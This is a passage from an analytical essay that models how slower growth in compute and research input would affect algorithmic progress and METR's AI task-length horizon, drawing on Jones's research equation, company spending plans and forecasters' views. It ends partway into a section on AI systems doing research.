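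If some of the measured gains come only from scale, r is lower than the simple ratio implies. For example, if larger training runs alone had contributed 63 per cent a year to a measured threefold gain, new research would account for only a 1.8-fold gain, and r would be 0.55 instead of 1. Epoch AI agrees that existing estimates overstate the returns to research for this reason.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what might happen if training compute stopped growing. The usual model equates capability, C, with effective compute, A·T. They replace it with

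C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability just as they do in the usual model. Once A passes T, further improvements have no effect until the laboratory gets more training compute. The table shows both versions for a laboratory whose training compute has levelled off at 100 units.

| Algorithmic efficiency, A | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
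|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

In this example, capability doubles twice more and then stops growing at T squared, even if researchers keep finding better algorithms. Its doubling time becomes infinite as soon as A reaches T, rather than lengthening gradually.

The stall could even be immediate. An outsider who calculates algorithmic efficiency as C ÷ T would be measuring whichever of A and T is smaller. If algorithms were already ahead of compute, measured efficiency would rise at the same rate as training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It would then stop rising as soon as training compute did, and no one could have predicted this from r or β.

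A limit on compute could also make new algorithms harder to discover. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An algorithm can also look poor at small scale but work well in a large model, so a laboratory that could run only small experiments might discard it.

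The evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale comes mostly from small training runs and one old design, the LSTM, so Cunningham and colleagues seem too confident in calling the conclusion certain. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that even a small error in how fast LSTMs improve with scale could greatly change their total. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models and most of the recent work on data.

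Even if the finding is right, it may reflect what laboratories were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company expecting much more compute next year has good reason to seek algorithms that will use it, but little reason to seek algorithms that need compute it will never have, which it could not test anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of training runs of a fixed size, as some academics already do. The 1.5-fold annual gain for small models would then understate what a determined effort could achieve.

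The NanoGPT speedrun somewhat supports this reply, since its contestants have progressed far faster than 1.5-fold a year on fixed hardware. But they began with a program that nobody had tuned for speed, and they could borrow methods that laboratories had developed with far more compute. Part of the gain came from using the chips more efficiently, which shortens training without reducing computation.

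## Evidence from model families and task length

Most people care more about what AI systems can do than about algorithmic efficiency. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) therefore extend Jones's equation to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete. They conclude that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon eventually takes twice as long to double.

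When Whitfill and colleagues wrote, METR's record looked like one steady trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they thought that growth might have sped up since 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, or a continuous rate of 1.19 per year. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research and training compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that it had grown nearly as fast as the horizon.

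### From compute to task length

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon, H, depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T. If γ (gamma) is the percentage rise in H from a 1 per cent rise in effective compute, then

g_H = γ · (g_T + g_A)

For algorithmic progress they use Jones's equation, with experimental compute as the only research input. On a balanced growth path, g_A equals r times the growth rate of experimental compute. If a laboratory always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, g_K, and

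g_H = γ · (1 + r) · g_K

The 1 in brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and r is the indirect effect of experiments that lead to better algorithms.

g_H and g_K were both roughly constant, so if r was constant, γ must have been too. The horizon then rises as a fixed power of effective compute, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that the same power will apply in the future. H and compute grew at nearly the same rate, so γ · (1 + r) was close to 1.

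The formula leaves out two delays. The first is the time algorithmic progress takes to adjust, which Whitfill and colleagues ignore because they put the half-life at months. That estimate would be too short if λ were as low as Stockfish's. The second is the time between finding a new algorithm and using it. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post about a different model, points out that a company has to spend compute on training with a new method before benefiting from it. A company with less compute would therefore also be slower to use its discoveries.

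### The Llama and Qwen test

If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute.

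The regression gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but used one slope for all of them. The shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The points level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size fell as the models got larger. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant in the models behind METR's trend. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have made it equally good at predicting text, which raised the R² to 0.949.

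They estimate γ at about 0.454. Without new ideas, a laboratory that doubles its training compute therefore lengthens its model's horizon by 37 per cent, and needs 4.6 times the compute to double the horizon. Since compute and horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, this γ implies an r of about 1.2, close to the estimates from laboratories' staff and spending.

The same γ gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. For the horizon to grow at a rate of 1.19 a year, effective compute must grow at 1.19 ÷ 0.454, or about 2.6. Subtracting the growth of training compute leaves 1.265 for algorithms, which is 3.5-fold a year. Like Epoch AI's tenfold figure, this estimate includes the training that follows text prediction. But its 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so its agreement with Ho's threefold figure is weak evidence for either.

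Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and other theories also predict a constant γ. The test also doesn't measure the indirect effect of experiments, because the algorithms within each family stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for about half the growth of effective compute, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar split between software and compute. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate regardless of how much compute researchers had, halving the growth of training compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

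### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 plan

To forecast the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep rising at its past rate. OpenAI's compute would then grow at about its past pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

AI agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80 per cent reliability on such tasks seven years later than on that trend.

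Delays are longer for harder milestones because more doublings remain when the slowdown starts. If the doubling time suddenly rises from seven months to 14, a milestone one doubling away arrives seven months late, and a milestone six doublings away arrives three and a half years late.

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time might complete only two-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, which puts its 80 per cent horizon two doublings behind its 50 per cent horizon. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), METR found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, 212 days at 50 per cent and 213 at 80 per cent. The gap therefore doesn't close, and more of the progress needed to reach any given task length happens in the slow period at 80 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent.

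The delays are longer still if γ falls as models get larger, because each doubling of the horizon then takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. The levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data might indicate such a fall. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the R² rose to 0.972, and the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. But a more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so the small improvement is weak evidence that γ falls.

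Adding staff as a research input makes less difference. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, the horizon grows about 45 per cent more slowly, instead of 50 per cent. Their formula gives staff a weight of 0.67, but Ho and Whitfill estimated that figure for compute. The slip hardly matters, because swapping the weights only changes the reduction between about 42 and 46 per cent.

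If compute stopped growing, hiring more staff would be a poor substitute. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, the horizon would eventually take about 14 times as long to double, even if the company kept hiring.

### What happened next

OpenAI now plans to spend more than it did in 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in a July presentation. Hess (2026) had reported an intermediate figure of $750 billion for spending by 2030 in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

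The forecast depends far more on how quickly spending rises from year to year than on its total. If OpenAI had 43 per cent more compute in every year than under the February plan, the horizon would eventually be about 43 per cent longer at any given date. That is about half a doubling, so at the old pace milestones would arrive less than four months earlier.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that METR's chart had already shown the time horizon, the length of tasks models can finish measured by how long they take a person, doubling about every four months. He cites The Information's account of the update, which gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6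 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could complete tasks that take people 110 minutes. If the old trend had continued from there, agents would have reached tasks that take a working week in late 2027. Whitfill and colleagues expected the compute slowdown to delay that milestone by about two years, but models seem to have reached it a year ahead of the old trend.

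Their date for month-long tasks now also looks much too late. The next table starts from a task length of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and counts a working month as 167 hours.

| Doubling time from September 2026 | Month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | spring 2027 |
| 7 months | late 2027 |
| 14 months | early 2029 |
| 37 months | early 2033 |

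The horizon would have to start doubling ten times more slowly than it does now for the 2033 forecast to come true.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, finds that human time predicts a task's difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon, about 4 minutes, was in that range, so some of the apparent change of pace since then could come from the mix of tasks.

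The other problem is that METR's tasks have clear measures of success, whereas much real research does not. The slower growth in the internal OpenAI data that Naam cites can't be used to defend the 2033 date, since Whitfill and colleagues were forecasting METR's measure. But it does mean an agent with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks may still be unable to do a month of ordinary research.

Other measures suggest that the speed-up was real, at least for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports faster progress on METR's horizon, the ECI and an index of mathematics tests. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change in the ECI to April 2024. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, shows no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and its record before 2025 is so short that a change would be hard to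 detect.

### Whether compute explains the speed-up

If the horizon and compute still grew at the same rate, compute would have to grow tenfold a year for the horizon to double every 3.6 months. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, calls a tenfold annual increase in capacity unrealistic and even a fivefold one ambitious.

There is little sign that compute grew that fast. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post that compares the formula with the record of 2024 and 2025, argues that companies progressed faster without raising compute costs any faster than before. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

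Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos, released in early 2026, may have benefited from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not repeat. But *Over eight months of progress in two* cites a guess of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training Mythos and places it roughly on the existing trend.

So the horizon's growth rate nearly doubled without a matching change in compute growth. This counts against a constant γ · (1 + r), but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Compute grew quickly throughout, and nobody has yet observed what happens to the horizon when compute growth slows.

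### Reasoning models as a new source of ideas

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, are the most likely explanation for the change in 2024. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to its measures and tested how well each predicted later results. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI warns that other accelerating curves also fit well, and that companies changed several things at about the same time, including how much reinforcement learning they used.

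OpenAI's own data suggest the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi, describes a chart of how well the company's models predicted text after pretraining. GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Apart from the gains from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must therefore have come from later stages of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data.

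Reasoning methods gave researchers a new set of ideas to explore, or in Jones's terms, a new pond to fish in. Efficiency can be split into pretraining and reasoning parts, whose growth rates add up to total growth. Reasoning methods started from a low level, where large proportional gains were easy to find, so total growth jumped. As researchers use up the easiest ideas, growth should fall back towards the rate that growth in research input can sustain.

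Companies could also expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute, because it started as a small share of training. That cannot continue once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for reasons like this. METR's November figures show no slowdown so far, and pretraining at OpenAI began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

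Alternatively, reasoning may have permanently changed how effective compute translates into longer tasks. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were not reasoning models, so the γ of 0.454 may be out of date. If γ had risen to about 0.88, the horizon would double every 3.6 months even if compute grew and algorithms improved no faster than before.

The two explanations imply different doubling times if compute growth slows. If γ is permanently higher, halving compute growth would eventually lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. If the boost is temporary, the doubling time would return to seven months even without a compute slowdown, and halving compute growth would lengthen it to 14.

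### AI systems as research assistants

AI assistance cannot explain much of the speed-up in 2024. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down, while newer ones appear to help them. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement that the researchers behind Mythos's advances had no significant help from the AI models of the time.

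The evidence for assistance is stronger from October 2025 onwards. Infobae reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models have since improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but in passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration was a return to normal.

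Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need to double the pace of AI progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must speed up by more than a factor of two. She suggests 2.5 to 3, and Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how much compute and algorithms each contribute gives about 3. If experiments and labour matter equally and growth in experimental compute hasn't sped up, the amount of labour must rise by the square of the acceleration, or four- to ninefold once she allows for some uncertainty about the size of the acceleration.

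Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff gave estimates of up to 12 times in informal polls, but METR considered them very weak evidence.

Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI assistance with research, because experimental compute is the only research input in their main formula. Suppose this assistance raised research labour tenfold and then levelled off. With labour and compute weighted equally, research input would rise 3.2-fold. If r is 1, A would end up 3.2 times as high as it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to about 11 months of algorithmic progress at the old rate. The formula would eventually work again, with horizon growth depending on how fast compute and staff were growing. But the horizon can grow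 faster than compute for as long as better AI systems keep adding to research input.

### How fast compute can keep growing

The case for a slowdown in compute rests partly on how long it takes to build things. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the time between planning an investment and using the result at each scale:

| What a laboratory needs | Approximate investment | Lead time |
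|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors also want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one, and longer lead times make them wait longer to find out. When Epoch AI wrote, OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

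Reaching a trillion dollars in ten years requires average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. If a dollar also buys 40 per cent more computation each year, the growth rate of compute falls by about a third. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, this slowdown would eventually lengthen a doubling time of seven months to about ten and a half months, or one of 3.6 months to about five and a half.

Epoch AI acknowledges that determined companies can build faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size normally takes a year or two. Laboratories can also increase training compute for another year or two by diverting compute from other uses. That would delay the direct effect on the horizon but leave less compute for experiments.

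Finance may become a constraint before construction does. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* summarises the July presentation seen by the Financial Times. OpenAI expects to take in $840 billion between 2026 and 2030 and to spend $856 billion on compute and $262 billion on everything else, leaving a shortfall of $278 billion. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, OpenAI is on course to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March. The company has also postponed its stock market listing.

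Even the larger plan implies slower growth in spending than in the recent past. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Starting from $13 billion, spending would have to grow about 2.0-fold a year to total $856 billion over the following five years, or 1.9-fold a year to total $600 billion. At a steady 2.0-fold, OpenAI would spend about $450 billion on compute in 2030, well over the $350 billion of revenue it expects that year. It therefore probably plans to increase spending faster at first and more slowly later, as in the projections that Whitfill and colleagues used. These totals also include the cost of serving customers, so research and training compute could grow at a different rate.

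Inside Anthropic, METR found no evidence that a shortage of training compute, experimental compute or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A slowdown starting around 2028, as in OpenAI's 2025 plan, would fall outside the period METR considered.

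## Comparison: the same slowdown under each estimate

The estimates of r and β come from fields that measure progress in different units, so the clearest way to compare them is to apply the same slowdown to each. The comparison uses a hypothetical laboratory that triples both its research input and its algorithmic efficiency every year, the rates that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI. Both grow at a rate of ln 3, or 1.10 a year, so they double every 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. The results below illustrate what the estimates imply and are not forecasts for a real company.

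### Borrowing r from another field

On a balanced growth path, efficiency grows r times as fast as research input. If input triples every year, efficiency therefore doubles every 7.6/r months.

| Where r comes from | r | Doubling time if input triples every year | Doubling time if input growth then halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.33 | 23 months | 45 months |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 9.1 months | 18 months |
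| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.95 | 8.0 months | 16 months |
| Assumed values for AI | 1 | 7.6 months | 15 months |
| Language models, with input measured by published papers | 1.9 | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Computer chips | 5 | 1.5 months | 3.0 months |

With the economy's r, efficiency would double about every 23 months before any slowdown. At that rate it would rise 13-fold over seven years, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measured a 700-fold gain since GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a similar doubling time for small AI models, 20.5 months, but about half that for the largest models.

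The r for chips, by contrast, is too high, since it would make efficiency rise 243-fold every year. The value of r depends on the unit of progress, so neither mismatch shows that AI research is easier than research across the economy or harder than chip design.

### Halving the growth of research input

AI's observed rate of progress is a better starting point. Suppose growth was balanced while efficiency doubled every 7.6 months, and the growth rate of research input then halves, so that input rises 1.73-fold a year instead of threefold. The doubling time then approaches 15 months, whatever the value of r. The last column of the table varies only because each row starts from a different doubling time.

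The slowdown would be noticeable sooner if λ is higher. Two years after the change, the doubling time would be 12.6 months if λ is 1, 10.2 months with Stockfish's λ of 0.39, and 9.1 months if λ is 0.2.

The 15-month figure also depends on growth having been balanced. If AI's true r were 0.83, as for Stockfish, the doubling time would already be lengthening from 7.6 months towards 9.1, and halving the growth of input would eventually raise it to 18 months.

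### Five years of slower research

If AI's record implies an r of 1, β and λ must be equal, which leaves only one number to choose. The next table uses three values: 0.2, the β for chips; 0.5, close to Stockfish's β; and 1, the highest possible value if researchers duplicate any of each other's work.

When input stays flat, the calculation for a β of 0.5 goes as follows:

- β × old growth rate × years = 0.5 × 1.10 × 5 = 2.75
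- new doubling time = 0.63 × (1 + 2.75) = 2.4 years
- gain in efficiency = (1 + 2.75)^(1/0.5) = 3.75² = 14-fold

For input that grows by a constant amount, suppose the laboratory had 33 units of research input a year ago, has 100 now, and adds 67 every year. After five years it has 433 units, compared with about 1,560 if the growth rate halves and 24,300 if input keeps tripling every year. Each cell gives the doubling time at the end of the five years and the total gain in efficiency.

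| Research input | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 0.6 years, 243-fold | 0.6 years, 243-fold | 0.6 years, 243-fold |
| Growth rate halves | 0.9 years, 91-fold | 1.1 years, 48-fold | 1.2 years, 30-fold |
| Grows by a constant amount | 1.1 years, 67-fold | 1.6 years, 29-fold | 2.3 years, 16-fold |
| Stays flat | 1.3 years, 41-fold | 2.4 years, 14-fold | 4.1 years, 6.5-fold |

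The laboratory keeps improving even with flat input. In five years, it makes as much progress as it used to make in 3.4 years if β is 0.2, or in 1.7 years if β is 1.

These figures depend most on the choice of β, and therefore of λ. With flat input, the gain at a β of 0.2 is about six times the gain at a β of 1. The value of β is also one of the least certain. Ho and Whitfill's average λ is 1.40, which they consider unrealistically high. Using that value for both parameters would give a doubling time of 5.5 years and a 4.7-fold gain.

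### Why a β of 3 does not fit

The economy's β of 3 is inconsistent with the laboratory's starting point. For r to be 1 with that β, λ would also have to be 3, which means that doubling research input would immediately make the flow of new ideas eight times as large. Even Ho and Whitfill's λ is less than 1.5. If β is nevertheless set to 3 in the formula for flat input, the doubling time is 11 years at the end of the five years, and the total gain is only 2.6-fold.

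Keeping λ at 1 does not solve the problem, because the laboratory would then be far from balanced growth. Its doubling time would rise from 7.6 months to 18 within a year, even if research input kept tripling. The equation also implies that algorithmic efficiency was zero less than five months before the starting date, which is impossible.

### From efficiency to task length

The time horizon depends on training compute as well as algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year. With the γ of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for the effect of effective compute on the horizon, and efficiency tripling every year, the horizon would double every

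0.69 ÷ (0.454 × (1.61 + 1.10)) = 0.56 years, or 6.8 months.

This is close to METR's old seven-month trend, although well short of the recent pace of 3.6 months.

If training compute and research input both stop growing and β is 1, efficiency rises 6.5-fold in five years, so the horizon rises by a factor of 6.5^0.454, or about 2.3. An agent that can complete 40-hour tasks today could then complete 94-hour tasks. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would double 8.6 times in that time, a 380-fold increase.

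Most of the loss comes from training compute. When it stops growing, the horizon's doubling time immediately jumps from 6.8 months to 17, before algorithmic progress has slowed. In the next table, research input stays flat and β stays at 1, and only the growth of training compute varies.

| Training compute | Rise in the horizon over five years | Number of doublings | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
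| Flat | 2.3-fold | 1.2 | 9 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 19-fold | 4.2 | 17 months |
| Grows 5-fold a year | 90-fold | 6.5 | 10 months |

Task length therefore depends far more on the growth of training compute than on β. If both inputs are flat, lowering β from 1 to 0.2 raises the five-year gain only from 2.3-fold to 5.4-fold. Nearly doubling γ to 0.88, a value that could account for the recent pace, has about the same effect.

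The last row describes an unlikely company. If it initially used 10 per cent of its compute for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, and its total compute stayed flat, it could increase training compute fivefold a year for about 17 months before it had none left for experiments. To continue for five years, it would have to keep buying chips rapidly and use all the extra ones for training.

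The first row may also be too optimistic, since, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some gains from better algorithms depend on larger training runs.

### Slowdowns that other forecasters expect

Several forecasters expect AI progress to slow for reasons that don't depend on Jones's equation. In February 2026, Toby Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argued that companies had obtained steady gains only by increasing compute exponentially, and that each way of using more compute would reach its limit. Compute for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that, so he expected only a small slowdown in 2026.

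Ord thinks the boost that AI gets from growing compute will roughly halve. Another participant, Ben West, asked whether Ord's argument implied that the boost would halve again with each generation of models. Ord replied that the slowdown would not follow a simple pattern, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and the use of more compute at run time each behave differently. He also acknowledged that researchers might keep finding new ways to use compute, which could allow the long-run trend to continue.

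In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord gave a reason to expect compute itself to grow more slowly. Part of the early growth came from companies spending a larger share of their money on AI and redirecting existing chip production towards it, and neither can go on indefinitely. His median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science, is 2038. That date reflects his doubts about whether current methods can teach skills that are hard to check automatically, as well as his view of compute growth.

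In *AI in 2040*, Sevilla and Edelman discuss a different limit. Training compute has grown partly because companies have made training runs longer. Edelman expects runs to stop getting longer, since a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and one that trains for too long delays its product. She expects training compute growth to slow from 5x a year to between 2.5x and 3x. Companies could delay the slowdown for a couple of years by using whole clusters for a single run, but she doubts that they will.

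Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and at that rate would reach this limit around 2027 (90 per cent range 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Removing a third of fivefold growth, on a logarithmic scale, leaves 2.9-fold growth, which agrees with Edelman's estimate. The two estimates are not independent, because Edelman leads Epoch AI's work on data and trends.

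*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Natural text for training would run out around the same time. Matching the progress made in the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years.

The table uses the task-length calculation to compare these forecasts with Epoch AI's forecast that longer construction times will cut compute growth by about a third. It shows the horizon's eventual doubling time, assuming r = 1 and a starting doubling time of 6.8 months. Treating Ord's view as a halving of compute growth is only a rough approximation.

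| Expected slowdown | If only training compute slows | If research input slows in the same proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Longer construction times (Epoch AI) | 8 months | 10 months |
| Training runs stop getting longer (Sevilla and Edelman) | 8 to 9 months | 10 to 12 months |
| Boost from compute halves (Ord) | 10 months | 14 months |
| Compute growth falls to a third or a quarter (*Slowdown After 2028*) | 11 to 12 months | 20 to 27 months |

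The first column fits Edelman's argument better, because a limit on the length of training runs doesn't reduce the compute available for experiments. The second column fits the argument from construction times, which affect all of a company's compute. All of these slowdowns are milder than flat input, because compute would still grow exponentially.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, is more optimistic about progress even if AI investment levels off as a share of the economy. It assumes that each year algorithms would still bring a threefold gain and better hardware a 1.4-fold gain, together raising effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. In Jones's model, algorithmic gains could not stay at threefold a year. If research input grew only as fast as hardware improved, algorithmic efficiency would rise 15-fold in five years with a β of 1, or 65-fold with a β of 0.2,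 rather than the 243-fold that constant threefold gains would bring. Progress would continue, as the reply says, but each tenfold gain in effective compute would take longer than the last until growth settled at its new rate.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the world's total stock of AI computing power will eventually slow from 3.3-fold a year to 2.5-fold. If growth in research input slowed in the same proportion, the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency would eventually rise from 7.6 months to about 10.

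However, the leading companies are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold from 2023 to 2025. But newer chips do more computation with the same power, so Epoch AI expects computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in another year. That is faster than the baseline's threefold growth, although companies can outgrow the industry only until they use most of its chips.

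Forecasters' recent record is another reason for caution about when a slowdown will come. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Experts, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had all expected slower progress than occurred, as had Todd himself. But compute grew rapidly throughout that period, so these errors are weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

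*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, forecasters behind the scenario, later revised the estimate to about 75 per cent. They also expected slower growth in training compute and human labour to reduce the pace further, before counting any help from AI systems.

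By November, METR's investigation of Anthropic had convinced Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) that AI was helping with research much more than they had thought. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now think AI will probably reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the group member with the shortest timelines had given AI only a 50 per cent chance of reaching that level before 2029. The new forecast is compatible with their forecast of slower growth in staff and compute, because AI systems could add enough research of their own to outweigh it.

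## Evidence from calibrated models in which AI does research

Once AI systems do research, research input can keep growing after a company stops hiring people and buying chips. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers then look for the next algorithm. Jones's equation still applies, but research input, R, now depends partly on algorithmic efficiency, A.

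### How feedback changes the equation

In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research, and R rises in proportion to A. If an improvement halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, for example, the company can run twice as many. Putting this into the equation for the growth rate gives

g = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β (r above 1) and slows down if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant even though staff and chips have stopped growing.

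In practice, people and experiments still matter. Let s be the percentage by which research input rises when A rises by 1 per cent and staff and chips stay the same. In the simplest case s is 1, and without AI researchers it is 0. The equation for the doubling time, D, becomes

dD/dt = (β − s·λ)·ln 2 − λ·g_X·D

where g_X is the growth in research input that comes from staff and compute. Feedback works like a lower β. If s·r is above 1, the first term turns negative, and the doubling time shortens even when g_X is zero.

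If s·r is below 1, the long-run growth rate is

g = r·g_X ÷ (1 − s·r)

If r is 1 and s is 0.5, AI's help doubles the long-run growth rate. But halving g_X still eventually doubles the doubling time, as it would without AI researchers.

In the next table, the laboratory whose research input and algorithmic efficiency both tripled every year stops adding staff and compute. Both λ and β are 1, so r is 1.

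| s | Doubling time after five years | Gain in efficiency over five years |
|---|---|---|
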